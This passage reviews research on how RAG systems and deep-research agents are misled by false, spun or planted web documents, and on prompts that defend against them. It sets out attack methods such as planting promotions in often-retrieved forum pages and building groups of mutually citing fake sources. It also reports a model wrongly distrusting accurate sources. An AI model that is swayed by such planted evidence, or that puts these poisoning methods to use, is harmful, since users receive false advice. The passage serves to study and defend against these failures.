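People may also pay more attention to who is speaking. Ge, Wu and colleagues built CONFACT, a set of questions paired with conflicting information from different sources. They found that RAG systems became less reliable at fact-checking when sources of varying credibility disagreed. A grader like Corrective RAG's doesn't measure credibility, so it would probably give a high score to any Reddit thread that names the right politician and repeats the claim.

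The labelling determines much of the difference between models' scores on unrelated and misleading posts, which limits what that difference can show about transfer. GPT-4 sorted the posts by whether they changed its verdict, so any model that resembles GPT-4 should do worse on the misleading ones almost by definition. A gap between the two scores would show that posts which fool GPT-4 also fool other models, but not how much more harm a misleading post does than an unrelated one when no model was used to select them.

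The comparison with no retrieval avoids that problem, but a search can return all three kinds of post together, so the total loss doesn't show how much harm each kind did. In the document-swapping experiments, most models did only slightly worse with irrelevant text but much worse with false text, so the misleading posts probably caused most of the loss here too.

Better documents do help models check political claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on 18 years of claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. It varied whether the models could reason at length, search the web, or read summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. It concluded that models were reliable only when they had the summaries, even if they could also reason and search the web. PolitiFact wrote the summarized articles to settle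 the claims being tested, and few operators have similar material for the questions their users ask.

### Health pages

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the University of Waterloo in Canada, had more control over what the models read. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, they used 49 questions about medical treatments from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Of these, 22 concern COVID-19 and 27 concern other treatments, including folk remedies such as duct tape for warts. Expert assessors had already judged real news articles and web pages on each question. Pages count as helpful if they agree with the medical consensus and harmful if they contradict it.

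People wrote both of those kinds. Amirshahi and colleagues added six "adversarial" kinds that a language model had written for an earlier study, which differ mainly in what the model started from. The researchers gave a model each question along with a single document, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash decide whether the reply agreed with the consensus. The table shows the percentage of replies that agreed when the question was worded neutrally. "General" means the questions that are not about COVID-19.

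| Document | Starting point | Phi-4, general | GPT-5, general | Phi-4, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7 | 81.6 | 95.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful | Human author | 96.5 | 98.7 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful | Human author | 34.8 | 43.4 | 63.7 | 80.2 |
| Rewriter | A harmful page, in a new style | 52.4 | 55.9 | 77.8 | 90.7 |
| Paraphraser | A harmful page, in new words | 55.5 | 57.7 | 71.0 | 85.5 |
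| Fact inversion | A helpful page, with its claims reversed | 30.6 | 37.1 | 74.1 | 82.9 |
| Examples from other questions | Harmful pages on other questions, as models to imitate | 18.3 | 25.3 | 45.6 | 73.6 |
| Examples from the same question | Harmful pages on this question, as models to imitate | 4.4 | 6.5 | 26.4 | 59.1 |
| Liar | Only the question and the wrong answer | 2.2 | 2.6 | 14.5 | 31.1 |

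Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, gave good replies 66.7 per cent of the time with no document, 96.5 per cent with a helpful one and 2.2 per cent with a Liar document. The first figure is uncertain because it comes from only 27 questions, 18 of which got good replies, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 per cent. The drop with a Liar document is not in doubt, since only about five of 229 replies were good.

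The other models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama-3-8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. With a Liar document, all six scored below 5 per cent on the general questions. All six are older than the models in use at the end of 2026, but GPT-5, the newest of them, did no better here than the much smaller Phi-4. A reply that took neither side also counted as a failure, so these scores are not attack success rates.

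Fact-inverted pages closely resemble counterfactual documents, so this study offers a rare check on whether such documents affect models as real misinformation does. The effects were roughly similar. For every model and both sets of questions, the score with an inverted page was within about 12 points of the score with a harmful page that a person had written. Tests that swap answers in true passages may therefore give a fair idea of the harm from ordinary false web pages, at least in medicine.

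Text written to mislead did far more damage than either. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that a Liar document is more fluent and confident because its author isn't tied to an existing page. It likely also does more damage because it addresses the exact question throughout, while a real page may mention the treatment only in passing. If so, the most harmful documents are also the most relevant.

The wording of false claims may also affect how well models detect them. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* that ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models. The models' safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from invented ones when the claims were written in familiar clinical language.

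On the general questions, Phi-4 did about 20 points better with the rewritten and paraphrased pages than with the original harmful pages, even though the new versions keep the originals' position. Perhaps the model that rewrote them toned down the claims. Whatever the cause, researchers who use a language model to produce "realistic" misinformation could end up with something milder than what people write.

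The Waterloo design doesn't test transfer directly, because it includes no irrelevant documents or noise-robust methods. Like the document-swapping experiments, it also skips the search step, which makes it somewhat less realistic but lets researchers control what each model reads.

### A helpful page beside a false one

Amirshahi and colleagues tested mixtures of documents only on GPT-4.1. For general questions worded to lean towards the right answer, the model scored 92.5 per cent with no documents and 1.7 per cent with a Liar document. Adding a helpful page to the Liar document raised the score to 39.1 per cent when the helpful page came first and 45.0 per cent when it came second. The helpful page recovered many correct answers, as correct documents did in RAG Security Bench, but the model still scored less than half of what it had with no documents.

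Results were more extreme with larger mixtures. With eight helpful passages and two bad ones, GPT-4.1 was right almost every time, whatever kind of bad passage it received. With two helpful passages and eight bad ones, and questions that again leaned towards the right answer, it scored 26 per cent on the general questions when the bad passages were fact-inverted and 4 per cent when they came from Liar documents. The 4 per cent appears to be one correct answer out of 23, so small differences in these tests mean nothing. The large differences suggest that GPT-4.1 mostly gave the answer that most of the passages supported.

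In one test, a standard ranking model chose the ten passages for each question from everything available for it. On average, more than nine of the ten were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13 per cent of the neutral general questions correctly. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main weak point of such systems. But adversarial documents made up more than three quarters of the collection before ranking, a proportion that few real searches face.

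### Why the COVID-19 questions came out differently

False documents did less harm on the COVID-19 questions. When given a harmful page, GPT-5 scored 80 per cent on those questions and 43 per cent on the general ones. Amirshahi and colleagues think the models' training data contained a lot of pandemic misinformation, and that developers paid special attention to the subject during safety training.

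Knowing more answers can't fully explain why GPT-4.1 resisted harmful pages better on the COVID-19 questions than on the general ones. Without documents, it did slightly worse on the COVID-19 questions, at 86.3 per cent against 88.9. With a harmful page, it scored 70.3 per cent on the COVID-19 questions and 37.7 on the general ones. Its COVID-19 answers may have changed less easily because its training data contained the right answers and also many rebuttals of the wrong ones.

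The COVID-19 pages came from a collection of news articles and the other pages from a general crawl of the web, so the harmful news articles may have been less blatant. This difference can't explain the gap with Liar documents, which a language model wrote from the question alone. The mix of correct answers could also matter, because if most of the COVID-19 treatments in the test don't work, a model that doubts every supposed cure will do well without weighing any evidence.

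If firm knowledge is what protected the models, the protection won't extend far. Duct tape for warts, for example, has had little public debate.

### How the user asks

Each health question came in three wordings. For example, in the neutral wording, the user asks whether the drug Dupixent can treat eczema, which it can. In the wording that leans towards the right answer, the user says their doctor recommended Dupixent for eczema and asks how it works. In the wording that leans towards the wrong answer, the user has heard that Dupixent can treat eczema, doesn't believe it, and asks the model to agree.

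The wording of the question often mattered as much as a moderate change in the evidence. On the general questions, without documents, the Qwen model scored 81.6 per cent when the question leaned towards the correct answer, 63.0 when it was neutral and 51.8 when it leaned towards a wrong one. With a harmful page, the scores were 53.1, 33.7 and 22.9, in the same order. A helpful page offset most of the effect of wording that leaned the wrong way, raising the score to 84.3.

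Amirshahi and colleagues report the same order across models and question sets, but their tables contain exceptions. On the COVID-19 questions with a helpful page, GPT-5 scored 95.8 per cent when the question leaned the wrong way and 86.0 per cent when it leaned the right way. Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores often barely changed with the wording, or rose when the question leaned the wrong way.

The study also can't show whether a model that gives in is deferring to the doctor or agreeing with the user, because its templates mix the two influences. For a treatment that doesn't work, the doctor appears in the version that favours the wrong answer, and the sceptical user in the version that favours the right one.

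Amirshahi and colleagues chose the documents themselves, so a question's wording couldn't change what the model read. In a real search, a slanted question could also bring back pages that share the user's false belief, as in the shark cartilage example from Liu and colleagues.

### When every sentence is true

Suppose researchers have run ten trials of a supplement, and two found a benefit while eight found none. A page that accurately describes only the two successful trials will convince many readers that the supplement works, but a program that checks the page fact by fact will find no errors.

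Paltering is the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression. *JANUS* (2026) draws on psychological research into paltering and tests whether language models distort facts this way when they have a goal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats paltering as a limit on those methods. A claim's soundness depends on what it states, so a sound claim can still mislead through what a reader will infer from it. Splitting a text into separate facts can preserve the truth of each fact but lose the text's implication.

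Checking single facts works better when the claim is arithmetical. The survey cites VeriFin, which compares financial claims with companies' filed data and accepted none of 600 incorrect claims. No comparable check exists for the supplement page, because its fault is that it leaves out eight trials.

Noise-robust methods have the same difficulty, since the page is relevant and supports the answer a reader will draw from it. Even Astute RAG would find no contradiction unless the model remembered the other trials. Filters can only remove text, and this page is missing information. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, found that misleading ones mostly kept to the subject of the article but changed its perspective. Adding the missing background or conditions often prevented the wrong inference. A RAG system would have to retrieve another document to do this.

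In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of spin in real medical writing. Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. They used the abstracts (summaries) of 30 cancer trials, none of which had found a statistically significant benefit on its main measure. For an earlier study, Boutron and colleagues had written a neutral version of each abstract, of nearly the same length, and replaced the treatment names with labels such as "treatment A".

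In one pair, both versions report that breast cancer took a median of 5.4 months to progress with treatment A and 3.4 months with the alternative, a difference that chance could easily explain. The published version concludes that treatment A was at least as effective and that the results slightly favoured it. The neutral version concludes that treatment A was not more effective. The neutral version also leaves out a secondary measure that looked good for treatment A and adds the death rates, which were similar. The versions in a pair can therefore differ in which results they include as well as in how they describe them.

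Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Since both versions describe the same trial, the ratings should be about equal. Spin raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.38 points. In the earlier study, it raised the ratings of clinicians and cancer researchers by 0.71 points. All 22 models were more susceptible than these experts. The models, all of which predate GPT-5, included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, several versions of Llama 2 and 3, and some specialized medical models.

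Many of these models could identify spin when asked. The models' average accuracy was 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97 per cent. Yet spin influenced even the models that scored above 80 per cent more than it influenced the experts. Similarly, BeliefRAG usually detected that its passages conflicted but still often gave the wrong answer.

The effect also carried over into summaries of the abstracts. Yun and colleagues had the models write plain-language summaries for a child of about ten. Three of the models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone, and their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary was based on a spun abstract than when it was based on a neutral one.

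Changing the prompt removed much of the bias. When the model had to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment in the same reply, the average effect of spin on its ratings fell from 3.38 points to 1.14, not far above the experts' 0.71. The effect was 2.59 when the model was given its own earlier verdict about spin, and 1.94 when it was given the correct verdict. Working through the question seems to help more than receiving the answer. However, the prompt specified the exact fault to look for, so its success is not evidence that methods for ignoring irrelevant documents also protect against misleading ones.

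Real abstracts with matched neutral versions make a realistic and unusually well-controlled test, but 30 trials in one branch of medicine is a small sample. Yun and colleagues therefore added 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and had GPT-4o write the neutral versions. Spin raised the ratings by only 1.99 points in this set, perhaps because GPT-4o removed less of it than the human editors had. The models' own verdicts about spin no longer made a difference, and the combined prompt helped less than it had with the cancer trials.

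## Tests of agents that search the web for themselves

An ordinary RAG system searches once and answers from the results. In a search agent, the language model writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. Deep-research agents, such as OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, are search agents that split a question into parts, run many searches, and turn their notes into a report with citations.

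Unlike an ordinary RAG system, an agent that comes across the false Nobel report about Houellebecq can check it. A search for the Swedish Academy's own announcement would probably show that the report is false. In Korn's tests, an agent without a search limit accepted plain false passages much less often than ordinary RAG did.

But the agent also decides when it has read enough, and a page that answers the question outright gives it a reason to stop. If it keeps searching, each search could retrieve a planted page, and the false answer can influence its later queries. A query such as "Houellebecq Nobel speech", for example, will mostly return pages about Houellebecq. The agent may also record the claim in its notes without the source, which makes a rumour look as reliable as an official announcement when the agent writes its report.

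*DRNOISE*, a test of search agents from July 2026, includes a mathematical model of the stopping problem. An agent has read a false claim and must complete m stages of checking to find evidence against it. Before each search, it stops with probability s and gives the false answer. If it does search, it completes a stage with probability p. Even with no limit on the number of searches, the probability that it finds the evidence is only

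$$\left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s+(1-s)\,p}\right)^m$$

The fraction is the chance of completing one stage before stopping. If s is 0.2, p is 0.5 and m is 3, the fraction is two thirds and the whole expression is about 0.30, so the agent gives the false answer 70 per cent of the time. The same agent could be right every time on a clean collection, because it stops early only in response to a false claim. The formula describes a worst case, since a real agent may stop early without accepting the claim.

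### Irrelevant pages and false pages

Most tests of agents compare misleading pages only with clean search results. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, also tested irrelevant pages, which makes theirs the most useful study of transfer. They replaced the search tool with a language model that writes one page for each query, and controlled what share of the pages was bad. The irrelevant pages are accurate but answer a different question, while the false pages are on the subject but contain serious errors.

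Twelve systems each answered 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions that the models could almost never answer from memory. With good pages, the systems answered an average of 66 per cent correctly. The average fell to 58 per cent when about half of the pages were irrelevant, and to 48 per cent when about half were false. False pages reduced accuracy by more than twice as much as irrelevant ones, although the proportion of good pages was the same.

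When every page was bad, the systems answered 17 or 18 per cent of questions correctly with either kind of page, since neither contained the answer. But the kind of page affected how often they gave a wrong answer instead of none. The table shows the percentage of questions answered wrongly. The remaining runs ended in a correct answer, an admission that the system didn't know, or no usable answer.

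| System | Good pages | All irrelevant | All false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 13.8 | 23.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 12.0 | 23.2 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 3.8 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Search-R1 | 19.5 | 79.2 | 89.5 |
| AutoRefine | 14.4 | 31.1 | 65.0 |
| DR-Tulu | 28.4 | 33.8 | 59.1 |
| DR-Tulu, reasoning switched off | 20.6 | 73.9 | 66.9 |
| Average of all twelve | 19.3 | 36.8 | 49.4 |

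Eleven of the twelve systems gave more wrong answers with false pages than with irrelevant ones. The system closest to a noise-robust method is AutoRefine, which summarizes the useful evidence after each search, a step meant to help it cope with noisy or irrelevant text. It gave wrong answers more than twice as often with false pages as with irrelevant ones.

That contrast makes AutoRefine look better at handling irrelevant pages than it was. It never gave "I don't know" as an answer, and in 62 per cent of its runs with irrelevant pages it failed to produce an answer in the required format. GPT-5-mini's rates at high effort were low for a similar reason, as it usually kept searching until it reached the limit of 100 searches. Rousseau and colleagues didn't test AutoRefine without its summary step, so the results can't show whether that step helped with either kind of page.

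Knowledge from training gave some systems a lot of protection. GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 66 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly without searching, and still got 60 per cent right when every page was false. On BrowseComp-Plus, where it had no such knowledge, nearly every system had close to zero accuracy when every page was false.

A deliberate attack could do more harm than these pages did. Rousseau and colleagues did not make the false pages agree with each other, so an agent that searched several times could notice that only the true pages were consistent with one another. Some of the errors were also easy for a person with background knowledge to spot.

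In a separate test, the pages were accurate but came from web addresses on a list of fake and misleading sites. Search-R1 answered 79 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 80 per cent when the sources looked respectable. Ignoring the source did no harm here because the pages were true, but the result suggests that Search-R1 would be just as likely to rely on a false page from a disreputable site.

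### Stopping at a direct answer

Each of the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* is a question whose answer no true document states directly. In one, the agent has to combine vendor lists, certificate dates and delivery times to find which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to Brindle Components. The misleading version of the collection keeps all those records and adds one trade publication article that names Orison Fabrication instead.

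The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. The last column covers only the questions that the model answered correctly without the false article.

| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, one false document | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |

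These models all worked inside the same simple search agent. The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in MiroFlow, a more elaborate framework for organizing a model's searches and notes. The model's accuracy there fell from 70 to 22 per cent. This 48-point drop is smaller than the 66-point drop in the simple agent, but MiroFlow ran only once in each condition and had different search limits, so the comparison doesn't show that MiroFlow is safer.

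No version of the test added an irrelevant document instead of the false one. But both versions of the collection contained a lot of unrelated text, and the clean scores show that the agents, with the retriever's help, could answer questions despite it. That ability did little to protect them from a single document on the right subject that gave a wrong answer.

Part of the damage came from agents ending their searches early. In one run with GPT-5.4, adding the false documents reduced the average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5 and the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a complete set of records from 45 to 16 per cent. It retrieved at least one true record in every task.

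More searching does not always lead the agent to the right answer. In two of the three runs the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving a record that disproved it. In one, the agent had to find a supplier whose April deliveries had all arrived on time. It retrieved a record showing that a Rook Machining shipment due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06. It retrieved the record again in its ninth and last search, then answered "Rook Machining". Without the false document, it had found the right supplier in five searches. The researchers picked these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how common the failure is.

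GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when it did not have to search. It answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly when given the false document and all the relevant records in a single input, compared with 12 when it searched for itself in the run used for this comparison. Most of its errors when searching therefore came from what it searched for and when it stopped.

The test is especially hard because the false document states its answer outright, while the true answer is scattered across several records. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the right answer, the score with the false document present rose from 12 to 63 per cent. The Nobel question is more like this easier version, and a question about a company's own suppliers is more like the original.

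### When the false page arrives

Deep-research agents write long reports, in which they can mention a false claim without endorsing it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted a false claim only when the agent endorsed it. They invented a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a language model write documents to support it. One such conclusion was that the chemistry program Gaussian has a new setting that solves a known problem in simulating electric fields.

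The study tested two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each. On average, 54.7 per cent of reports endorsed the false conclusion when one misleading document was available, and 58.3 per cent did when there were five. No reports endorsed it without misleading documents, which is unsurprising because an agent is unlikely to invent the same software setting by itself. The study did not test irrelevant pages. Counting endorsements of the false conclusion would have shown little about their effect anyway, because an irrelevant page can't supply that conclusion.

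The timing of the false documents mattered much more than their number. The share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion was 40.5 per cent when the documents appeared in the first search and 85.5 per cent when they appeared in the last search before the agent wrote its report. For WebThinker, the share rose from 27.7 to 87.7 per cent. Further research thus often displaced an early false finding, which is good evidence that continuing to search can protect an agent. The protection was only partial, since many reports still endorsed the false conclusion when the agent had the whole research process to check it.

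Entirely made-up claims are harder to check. A search can find pages that name the real Nobel winner, but there may be no page saying that a chemistry program lacks a particular setting. An agent that treats a claim as supported because it finds nothing contradicting it will accept the made-up claim.

The models could recognize these documents as false when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access all judged it misleading, and three of those five also powered the agents. Yun and colleagues found a similar result with medical abstracts, where spin still affected the ratings of models that could identify it.

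Some of the agents' apparent resistance to misleading documents came from not retrieving them. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, 76 per cent of DeerFlow's reports endorsed the false conclusion, compared with 55 per cent of WebThinker's. About 17 percentage points of that 21-point gap arose because WebThinker retrieved a misleading document for fewer tasks, and only about 4 because it was less likely to endorse the false conclusion when it did retrieve one.

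The documents' style and apparent source also mattered. Documents written like scientific papers persuaded the open-source systems 61 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for those written like social media posts. Gemini Deep Research endorsed the conclusion in 54 per cent of reports when the documents seemed to come from a prestigious institution, but in only 8 per cent when the source had little authority. Zhu and colleagues could not alter Gemini's web searches, so they supplied the documents through its local file feature. An agent has more reason to trust such files than a random web page, so the 54 per cent figure may overstate the danger from the web.

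### The same few forum pages

Running many searches protects an agent only if they lead to different sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that searches for different questions often return the same pages. They ran 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as antivirus software and restaurants, through three open-source systems: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages retrieved came from sites where the public posts the content, such as Reddit and YouTube. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

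The researchers simulated adding a short promotion for an invented product or business to one of these recurring pages. They altered the text on its way to the agent, leaving the real page unchanged. When they altered one page per subject, the agents received the promotion in 57 to 76 per cent of runs, and 22 to 37 per cent of all reports named the invented product or business.

Another test diluted the additions by giving the systems full Reddit threads, so the additions made up at most about 4 per cent of the retrieved text. Among runs in which the agent received an addition, 30 to 53 per cent of reports still named the invention.

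A mention is weaker evidence of harm than an endorsement, and all three systems used an older model, GPT-4o-mini. The altered pages were compared only with unaltered ones, not with pages containing irrelevant additions. However, OmniThink has a step that resembles a noise-robust filter. For each section of the report, it keeps only the three passages most similar to that section's subject. When OmniThink received text from a single altered page, 38 per cent of its reports named the invention, compared with 49 per cent for STORM and 51 per cent for Co-STORM. The filter probably helped, but the systems also differ in other ways.

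A filter that removes clumsy writing would tend to discard genuine forum posts and keep the planted promotional texts, which were slightly more fluent. Blocking all sites where the public can post stopped the attack on Co-STORM and lowered its report quality by only 0.04 on a five-point scale. But Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov doubt that this score reflects the value of first-hand advice from other users.

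The researchers did not test the attack on commercial systems because that would have meant putting false text on the live web, which they considered unethical. They instead counted citations to sites where the public can post. These made up 12.1 per cent of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4 per cent of OpenAI Deep Research's, so the two products may differ a lot in how exposed they are to the attack.

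### Recommending a promoted product

The choice of language model can matter more than how much the agent searches. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in the same basic search agent on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the ten search results with pages promoting a particular product or service, and counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended that product or service. They assumed that the attacker's pages reach the search results, and they compared the attacks only with clean results, not with irrelevant pages.

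The attacks succeeded 13.4 per cent of the time on average. The rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Hidden instructions to the agent succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time on average. Pages that imitated an authoritative source succeeded 14.2 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 24.8 per cent for groups of seemingly independent pages that agreed with each other, and to 37.2 per cent for groups that also cited each other. Current models have apparently learned to ignore instructions in web pages, but many still accept false evidence.

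Such groups of pages exploit an agent's habit of looking for a second source, which is supposed to protect it. With Gemini 3 Flash, the attack's success rate rose from 39 to 55 to 77 per cent as the number of different sources that agreed rose from one to three. Repeating a single source had almost no effect. An agent that checks a second page can therefore become more confident in a false claim if the same person wrote both pages. Extra documents made little difference to the open-source systems that Zhu and colleagues tested. This may be because one document was enough to support an invented claim that no other document addressed, whereas a promoted product has to compete with well-known rivals.

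The models that searched most were not the most resistant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches and recommended the promoted product in 9.1 per cent of cases. Claude averaged 2.3 searches, and often pointed out that some pages looked coordinated, then answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4, and Chen, Ren and colleagues suspect that it relied mainly on knowledge from its training.

A smaller test on add-ons for AI agents, a newer subject, supports that suspicion. When three false sources promoted an invented add-on for the open-source assistant OpenClaw, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and Claude in none. But with clean search results, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons. Claude therefore avoided recommending the invented add-on partly because it distrusted sources on this subject even when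 they were accurate.

### Instructions to verify

If agents accept false pages because they stop checking, telling them to check might help. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify the answer and keep searching raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document from 12 to 28 per cent. Two instructions that were more specific raised it to 67 and 64 per cent. Both warned the agent that summary documents might state an answer directly and told it to trust the underlying records instead. These instructions describe the kind of false document used in this test, but an operator will rarely know in advance what form a false document will take.

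Chen, Ren and colleagues tried a prompt, based on guidelines from the software security organization OWASP, that told the agent to scrutinize and compare sources and watch for hidden instructions. The attacks' success rate fell from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 17.4 to 6.1 with MiniMax-M2.7. They also ran the same models inside OpenClaw with nearly default settings. Doing so lowered the rate for DeepSeek and MiniMax but raised it slightly for Gemini, whose rate for pages imitating an authority rose by 32 percentage points.

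Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow only. The first was a prompt asking the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable sources confirmed it. The second was a refinement step, in which another agent checked the important claims in the finished report and corrected or removed those it could not support. Without a defence, 60 to 76 per cent of reports endorsed the false conclusion, depending on the language model. This fell to 37 to 57 per cent with the prompt, 20 to 58 per cent with the refinement step, and 15 to 62 per cent with both.

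Combining the defences worked best with two of the three models. With Intern-S1-Pro, the prompt alone lowered the rate from 76 to 57 per cent, but adding the refinement step raised it to 62. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, including the misleading documents, so it could retrieve the false claim again and take it as confirmation.

As with the prompt about spin, these gains come from telling models to look for false or unsupported claims, so they are not evidence that practice with irrelevant text helps models resist misleading text.

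### Cases in real products

Commercial assistants have repeated misleading text from the web. In the best-known case, which Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov recount, Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A single forum post can thus become advice in a widely used product, but the person who wrote the joke was not trying to influence an AI system.

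The evidence about planted text is less direct. After an early version of the paper became public, several online communities reported that people had targeted them with posts meant to manipulate AI answers. Some moderators changed their practices in response, including those of a forum on medical supplements. These reports show that people are trying to manipulate AI answers, but not that any assistant repeated the posts.

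Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM while simulating posts that promoted a nonexistent compound. The agent received the false text for 21.5 per cent of the questions, and its report named the compound for 10 per cent. These figures are estimates for one open-source system under a simulated attack. Nobody can work out the rate for commercial assistants from publicized mistakes, because most people who receive a plausible false recommendation have no reason to report it.
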